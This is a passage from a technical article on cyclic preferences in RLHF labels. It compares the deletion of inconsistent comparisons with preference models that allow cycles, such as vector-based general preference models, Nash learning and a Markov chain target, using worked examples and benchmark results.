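4. Repeat with the responses that are left, then delete the results that contradict the ranking.

With margins as weights, A in the example has a total of 6 − 2 = 4, while B and C each have −2. The heuristic therefore ranks A first, then puts B ahead of C because B beats C. This order gives the repair that changes the least total weight. If the developer records only which response won each pair, all three have one win and one loss, and the heuristic has to choose arbitrarily.

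### When deletion removes real disagreement

Three groups of consistent labellers can produce almost the same votes. Suppose four people rank the responses A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B 7–3, B beats C 7–3, and C beats A 6–4. People with fixed rankings could not produce the original 8–2 result alongside the 7–3 and 6–4 results, because the shares 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 2.1, and fixed rankings limit the sum to 2.

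The smallest repair again removes C's win over A. The remaining results match the ranking of the group of four, although six of the ten people prefer C to A. The repaired ranking puts A first, even though three people rank it last. Nobody made a mistake, so the repair only removes information about what these people want.

Training magnifies the change. Suppose the reference model writes the three responses equally often and the penalty coefficient β is 0.1. With scores fitted to all the votes, the trained model would write A 75% of the time, B 20% and C 5%. With scores fitted after the repair, it would write A more than 99.9% of the time.

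The developer could instead keep every vote and model the groups, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* does for a language model's choices. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* calls the Bradley–Terry assumption "data wasteful" for populations like this one.

### Evidence that removing cycles helps

Three projects measured the effect of removing inconsistent comparisons. In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combined several AI judges to select the best response. Yu and colleagues filtered the data used to train an AI judge. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed cycles from AI feedback before using it for reinforcement learning.

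| Project | Source of labels | Gain measured against | Without removal | With removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Three small AI models | Four benchmarks with checkable answers and one with an AI judge | 54.9 | 56.1 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | Human judgments | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| *Voting with the Graph* | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1's judgments on Arena-Hard | 51.6 | 52.9 |

All the labels came from AI models, and only Yu and colleagues measured the gain against human judgment.

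Hu and colleagues had Qwen2-72B write ten responses to each question. Three smaller models compared the responses, and the researchers added up their preferences before applying the Eades heuristic. They then ranked the responses by how many others each one beat, directly or through a chain of comparisons. The best single judge scored 52.7. Combining the judges raised this to 54.9, and deleting cycles added another 1.2 points. The score rose on all five benchmarks, which is reasonable evidence that deletion helps when questions mostly have correct answers.

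The method also provably recovers the true preferences with high probability as the number of judges grows. The proof assumes that each judge reverses any true preference less than half the time, and that different judges' errors are independent. If all the judges favour longer answers, adding more of them will not remove that bias.

Yu and colleagues' filter, ELSPR, works on groups of answers connected by cycles. It ranks the answers in each group by their number of wins and keeps only the judgments that agree with that ranking. The filter removed about 20% of the training data. On their measure of how many answers belong to such groups, the judge trained on the filtered data scored 50.5%, compared with 64.3% for the judge trained on the unfiltered data. Deleting a random 20% made little difference, so the improvement in consistency did not come simply from using less data.

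Agreement with people rose by only 0.6 points, with gains of 0 to 1.2 points across the five training sets. Human annotators agree with one another only 65.7% of the time on this benchmark, so there may have been little room for improvement. The researchers did not report agreement with people for the random deletion.

Some of the gain from filtering may come from removing position bias rather than cycles. Qwen2.5-Max judged every pair in both orders, and when its choice changed with the order, the filter could keep at most one of the two judgments.

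*Voting with the Graph* deletes contradictory comparisons while the language model is training. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and an AI judge compares every pair. The Eades heuristic ranks the responses and removes the results that contradict its ranking. Each response's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. The reported scores are averages over five training runs.

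| How the researchers computed rewards | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Win rates, with all results kept | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Random deletion to break cycles | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Reversal of results to break cycles | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| HodgeRank (least-squares scores, with all results kept) | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Deletion with the Eades heuristic | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

The gain over win rates is about two standard errors. The gain over HodgeRank, which deletes nothing, could easily be noise, so most of the benefit may come from a better way of computing scores than from deletion.

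Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that deletion works because random errors appear in more cycles than correct results do. In their simulations with 8 to 12 responses and one true ranking, 85% of the deleted results were errors, compared with 20% of all results. They acknowledge that the method works less well with only three responses. Suppose each of the three pairs gets one label, which has an 80% chance of being right. If the labels form a cycle and the developer deletes one at random, the deleted label has a 60% chance of being correct.

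The judge prompt that produced the fewest cycles was also the least accurate of the four that Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared. It produced cycles in 2.3% of samples and was 76.8% accurate, while the prompt with the most cycles (6.7%) had the highest accuracy, 85.7%. They explain that a cautious judge declares more ties, which leaves fewer results that could form a cycle.

### When repair is justified

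A developer should delete or reverse comparisons only when the labeling question has one correct ranking of the responses, the errors are independent, and collecting more labels is impractical. Judgments of which response contains fewer factual errors could meet these conditions, but judgments of overall quality usually do not.

| Cause of the cycle | What to do |
|---|---|
| Chance | Collect more labels, or delete comparisons under the conditions above |
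| Consistent labellers who disagree | Keep all the votes |
| Mixed prompts | Separate the votes by prompt, or add the missing context |
| One labeller using several criteria | Ask for a separate judgment on each criterion |
| Limited attention | Relabel with more time or a fact-check |
| No settled preference | Allow a tie, or leave out all of that labeller's judgments on the item |

When the cause of a violation is unknown, it is safer to keep all the votes and fit scores to them, because a consistency test can't show which of the conflicting choices was wrong. The same limit applies to the training penalty Andrews proposes for incoherent spending decisions.

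Before repairing anything, the developer should set aside some human labels and leave them unedited. The developer can then use these labels to test models trained on the repaired data, on all the original data, and on the original data with the same number of random deletions. Repairing the test labels too would automatically favour the repair in this comparison.

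## Preference models that allow cycles

A developer can change the model instead of repairing cyclic data. A preference model predicts p(A,B) for each pair of responses without scoring them individually, so it can fit cycles that no single ranking can. RLHF normally maximises a score for each response, so training with a preference model needs a different target.

In the earlier example, four of ten people rank three responses A > B > C, three rank them B > C > A, and three rank them C > A > B. Together, they choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70%, and C over A 60%.

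### Predicting each pair directly

The simplest preference model is a classifier that takes the prompt and both responses together as input and outputs the probability that the first response is better. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, built one for summaries by telling a language model that it was an expert rater and asking it to output 1 or 2.

The number of times labellers compare each pair affects a classifier less than it affects a reward model. In the earlier cycle of 70% majorities, a reward model ranked A first when labellers compared A with C half as often as the other pairs. A classifier with enough labels on each pair would still predict 70% for all three pairs. But if labellers never compared A with C, it would have to extrapolate from similar pairs.

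Classifiers have two practical drawbacks. Their predictions change with the order of the responses, even when developers shuffle the order during training. They are also slow for large sets, because comparing every pair among ten responses takes 45 calls, while a reward model needs ten. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to remove both drawbacks in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*.

### Vectors in place of scores

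Zhang and colleagues propose the general preference model, which gives each response a vector, or short list of numbers. If A has the vector (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), the log-odds of choosing A over B are

L(A,B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Swapping the two responses only reverses the sign, so their order cannot affect the prediction. The model computes each vector from one response alone, so comparing ten responses takes only ten model calls. If the second number in every vector is 1, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry rule.

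Letting both numbers vary makes cycles possible. The vectors (1, 0) for A, (0, 0.85) for B and (−1, −0.41) for C reproduce the ten people's choices.

| Choice | Calculation | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 × 0.85 − 0 × 0 | 0.85 | 70% |
| B over C | 0 × (−0.41) − 0.85 × (−1) | 0.85 | 70% |
| C over A | (−1) × 0 − (−0.41) × 1 | 0.41 | 60% |

Responses A, B and C can be drawn as arrows from a common centre, with A pointing right, B pointing up, and C pointing down and to the left. One response beats another if the shorter turn from its arrow to the other's is anticlockwise, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

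Each additional pair of numbers in a vector adds another term of this kind. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough vectors can reproduce any set of preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. They used two to eight numbers per response in their experiments.

### Adding a score back

Two numbers per response cannot represent both the cycle and a fourth response, D, that is clearly better than the other three. Apart from rounding, the vector of A, 0.48 times the vector of B, and the vector of C add up to zero. The same weighted sum of D's log-odds against A, B and C must therefore also be zero, whatever vector D has, so D cannot beat all three.

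Four numbers are enough here, because two can represent the cycle and two can act as a score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* argues that, for vectors of any length, the problem returns with more complicated cycles. Its proof fixes the vectors of the responses in the cycle, although other vectors could give the same preferences and allow the model to represent D as well. The conclusion still holds if the model must match the probabilities exactly. For example, suppose five responses stand in a circle and each beats the next two by the same margin. With four numbers per response, a model that matches these margins exactly cannot also represent a sixth response that beats all five.

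The paper's hybrid model therefore keeps an explicit score and adds the vector term to it:

L(A,B) = r(A) − r(B) + (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁).

The ten people's log-odds divide into scores of 0.15 for A, 0 for B and −0.15 for C, plus a cyclic part of 0.70 on each pair. Giving D a score of 2 puts it ahead of all three and leaves the cycle among them unchanged.

This resembles the Hodge decomposition, but a trained hybrid model may not cleanly separate the ranking from the cycles. The vector term is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero; otherwise it also contains some of the ranking. In one trained model, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), so a developer could not treat the score term as the full measure of quality.

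### A target without a score

Munos and colleagues train the language model towards a mix of responses that no other response beats on average. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Two players each choose a response, possibly at random, and the probability of winning is the probability that people prefer the player's response. If π is the trained model's mix and π′ is a rival's, the target is the π that maximises

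min over π′ of p(π, π′),

where p(π, π′) is the probability that a response drawn from π beats one drawn from π′.

For the ten people, write a, b and c for the shares of A, B and C in the mix. If A breaks even against the mix, its 20-point advantage over B must balance its 10-point disadvantage against C. The same reasoning for B gives a second equation:

0.2b − 0.1c = 0 and 0.2c − 0.2a = 0.

So c = 2b and a = c. Since the shares add up to one, the solution is A 40%, B 20% and C 40%.

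| Response | Against A (40% of the mix) | Against B (20%) | Against C (40%) | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

In the earlier calculation, ordinary RLHF with β = 0.1 produced a mix of 75% A, 20% B and 5% C. C beats that mix 53.5% of the time, whereas nothing beats the Nash mix more than half the time.

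The Nash mix and the RLHF mix tie when compared directly, because every response wins exactly half its comparisons with the Nash mix. The RLHF mix gives the ten people their first choice more often (37.5% of the time versus 34%) and their last choice less often (30.5% versus 34%), so the Nash mix is not better for them. Nash learning is designed to protect against the strongest rival, not to please people on average.

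Stronger support for A over B can also, surprisingly, make the model write A less often. If people chose A over B 80% of the time instead of 70%, the Nash solution would be A 33%, B 17% and C 50%. A's share would fall because B becomes a weaker rival to C, and C beats A.

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash solution reflects diverse preferences better than a single highest-scoring response. They also value its stability. When three groups of labellers are almost equal in size, a small change in their numbers can make a model that only maximises reward switch entirely from one response to another, while the Nash shares change only slightly.

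This diversity depends on having no overall winner. Liu and colleagues prove that if no two responses are tied, the Nash solution is a mix exactly when no response beats every other by a majority, and the mix then contains at least three responses. If one response does beat all the others, even by 51% to 49%, the solution without a penalty produces only that response.

This corrects the ranking in Xing's example, where majorities prefer A to each alternative but Bradley–Terry ranks B first. It is less attractive in the example with three colours, because the model would always write blue, which three of the five people like best and the other two like least.

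### Reaching the mix by training

In practice, the language model usually trains against a copy of itself. It writes a response, the copy writes another, and the preference model's probability that the first is better is the reward.

This self-play may never settle. When the model writes mostly A, C earns the highest reward, so the model shifts to C, then to B, and back to A. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) explain in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that under a standard method the latest model circles the solution, and only the average of all past models approaches it. Using that average would require storing and running many language models.

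A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model can stop the circling, but it also changes the solution. Munos and colleagues use such a penalty, with an opponent that blends the current model and the reference model. Wang and colleagues instead replace the reference model with the current one at regular intervals. They prove that, under their assumptions, this leads to the solution of the problem without the penalty.

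Wang and colleagues tested the method on safety prompts with Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model. After three rounds, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers 79.5% of the time and the starting model's 9.6% of the time; the rest were ties. Without self-play, on the same number of prompts, the figures were 30.1% and 15.7%. They conclude that a model can overfit to its opponent, much as it can overfit to a reward model. The comparison supports self-play but does not show that a preference model works better than a reward model, because the baseline was the starting model.

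### A Markov chain instead of a game

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that Nash learning is too pessimistic because it prepares for the worst possible opponent. They propose improving one response at a time. From a current response x, the method moves to a response y with probability proportional to

(reference model's probability of y) × exp(U(x,y)),

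where U(x,y) measures how strongly people prefer y to x. After many moves, the share of time spent on each response settles down, and those shares become the training target.

For the ten people, let U be the log-odds and let the reference model generate every response equally often. From A, the weights are 1 for staying at A, 3/7 for moving to B and 3/2 for moving to C. The corresponding probabilities are 34%, 15% and 51%. In the long run, the chain spends 38% of its time at A, 32% at B and the rest at C.

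Nash learning with the same U and an equivalent penalty gives almost the same result, with A at 39%, B at 31% and C at 30%. Koriyama and Liang prove that the two targets agree closely when the cyclic part is small. When there is no cyclic part, both reduce to ordinary RLHF. They illustrate the agreement with a simulation of 20 artificial responses, which supports the mathematics but does not show that either target produces better language models.

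They also suggest using the chain to revise answers that a user rejects. In their example, three people have the rankings of a Condorcet cycle, and one of them keeps asking until their favourite answer appears. This takes three attempts on average if the model draws each answer independently from the Nash mix, and two if it always moves to the answer that most people prefer to the current one. However, a model that drew answers at random without repeating a rejected one would also take two on average.

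### Measured gains

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their general preference model could learn cycles. They built four datasets of 216 to 363 instances from UltraFeedback, which rates responses separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The general preference model predicted 100% of the choices in every dataset, while Bradley–Terry predicted 50% to 62.9%.

The researchers created these cycles by switching criteria between pairs. For example, they might prefer A to B for honesty, then B to C for helpfulness. The test shows that the model can represent cycles, but not how often people's preferences form them. The paper compares Bradley–Terry's results to random guessing, but a model that gives each response a single score can get at most 66.7% of the choices in a three-response cycle right, because any ranking gets at least one of the three wrong.

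Zhang and colleagues also describe two cases in which they think a cycle could arise without a change of criterion. They suggest what different evaluators might prefer, but did not collect those preferences. In one case, the cycle requires people to prefer B to C, although C is rated higher on three of the four criteria.

Ordinary benchmarks are a better measure of the practical benefit. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, where a model must pick the better of two responses. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* used a version of the same training data and the harder RewardBench 2, where the choice is usually among four. The table gives average scores in percent.

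| Preference model | Gemma-2B, RewardBench | Gemma-2B, RewardBench 2 | Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 74.9 | 55.9 | 90.6 | 70.1 |
| General, 2 numbers | 80.3 | 55.3 | 91.4 | 70.1 |
| General, 4 numbers | 80.4 | 56.4 | 91.6 | 69.7 |
| Hybrid, score plus 2 numbers | – | 57.6 | – | 71.0 |
| Hybrid, score plus 4 numbers | – | 57.1 | – | 70.7 |

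The general preference model's large gain with Gemma-2B on RewardBench almost disappears on RewardBench 2. The hybrid model beats Bradley–Terry by up to 1.7 points with Gemma-2B and 0.9 points with Llama, but minor design choices have effects about as large. For example, with Llama and four-number vectors, removing the limit on the vectors' length raised the hybrid's score from 70.7 to 71.3, although the paper presents that limit as an improvement.

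Both benchmarks also have designated right answers, so their labels do not form cycles. A gain on them could come from the extra parameters rather than a better representation of cyclic preferences. Allowing cycles among language models barely improved predictions of held-out Arena votes.

To test whether these preference models produce better language models, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds with an existing self-play method, using either Bradley–Terry or the general preference model to judge its responses. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the trained models' answers with its own on AlpacaEval 2.

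| Preference model used in training | Win rate | Length-corrected | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 2B | 42.1% | 40.0% | 2,136 |
| General, 2B | 45.6% | 36.1% | 2,498 |
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | 40.9% | 42.6% | 1,948 |
| General, 8B | 41.6% | 39.5% | 2,385 |

The general preference model raised the raw win rate but lowered the length-corrected one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its vectors may capture the value of comprehensive answers. The results are equally consistent with a stronger bias towards long answers.

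Llama-3-8B did better on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with an AI judge, when trained with the hybrid model. The best result cannot be credited to the hybrid model alone, because it also used a new schedule that changes the weights of the score and the cyclic part over time. With preference models built on Gemma-2B, the hybrid and its schedule reached a win rate of 46.8%, against 42.1% for the general model and 40.9% for Bradley–Terry with standard self-play. The schedule gives the cyclic part no weight in the first round. By the third, it gives the cyclic part a weight of 0.42 and the score 1.58, so the strongest result came from training that relied mainly on the score.

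### What the flexibility costs

Allowing cycles requires more data. Under Bradley–Terry, nine comparisons that connect ten responses are enough to predict the other 36 pairs. Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, each of the 45 pairs has its own preference probability. A neural network can learn from similar pairs under other prompts, but learning real cycles still requires labels on every pair among three or more responses, and most RLHF datasets lack these labels.

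A preference model that allows cycles is also harder to inspect and use. A reward model can rank ten candidate answers by score, but a preference model may predict that each of the ten loses to another. The developer can still rank them by average predicted win rate, but adding or removing a poor candidate can change the order of the others.

A flexible model can also learn labelling errors as if they were preferences. In the earlier medicine example, a cycle arose because labellers missed the wrong dose in a polished answer when they compared it with a clear one. If 60% of labellers preferred the polished answer in that comparison, and the majorities in the other two comparisons were 70%, Nash learning would produce the polished answer, with its wrong dose, 40% of the time. Ordinary RLHF with β = 0.1 would produce it 5% of the time, because it has the lowest average win rate.

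When disagreement explains the cycle, a more restrained alternative is to model several rankings, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* does. The developer can then inspect each ranking and decide how much weight to give it.

Pairwise labels alone may not reveal the groups, as Raheja and Pochhi point out. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly in a second population where half rank them B, C, A and half rank them A, C, B. Rankings of all three responses would distinguish the two populations, as would records of which comparisons came from the same person.

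Before giving up the single score, a developer can compare a reward model with a preference model of similar size trained on the same labels. The fairest test uses new prompts with three or more responses each, where several people have judged every pair. If the preference model predicts those judgments no better than the reward model, its extra flexibility has no demonstrated benefit for that dataset. If it does better, the developer still has to check whether the cycles reflect what people want or mistakes they share.
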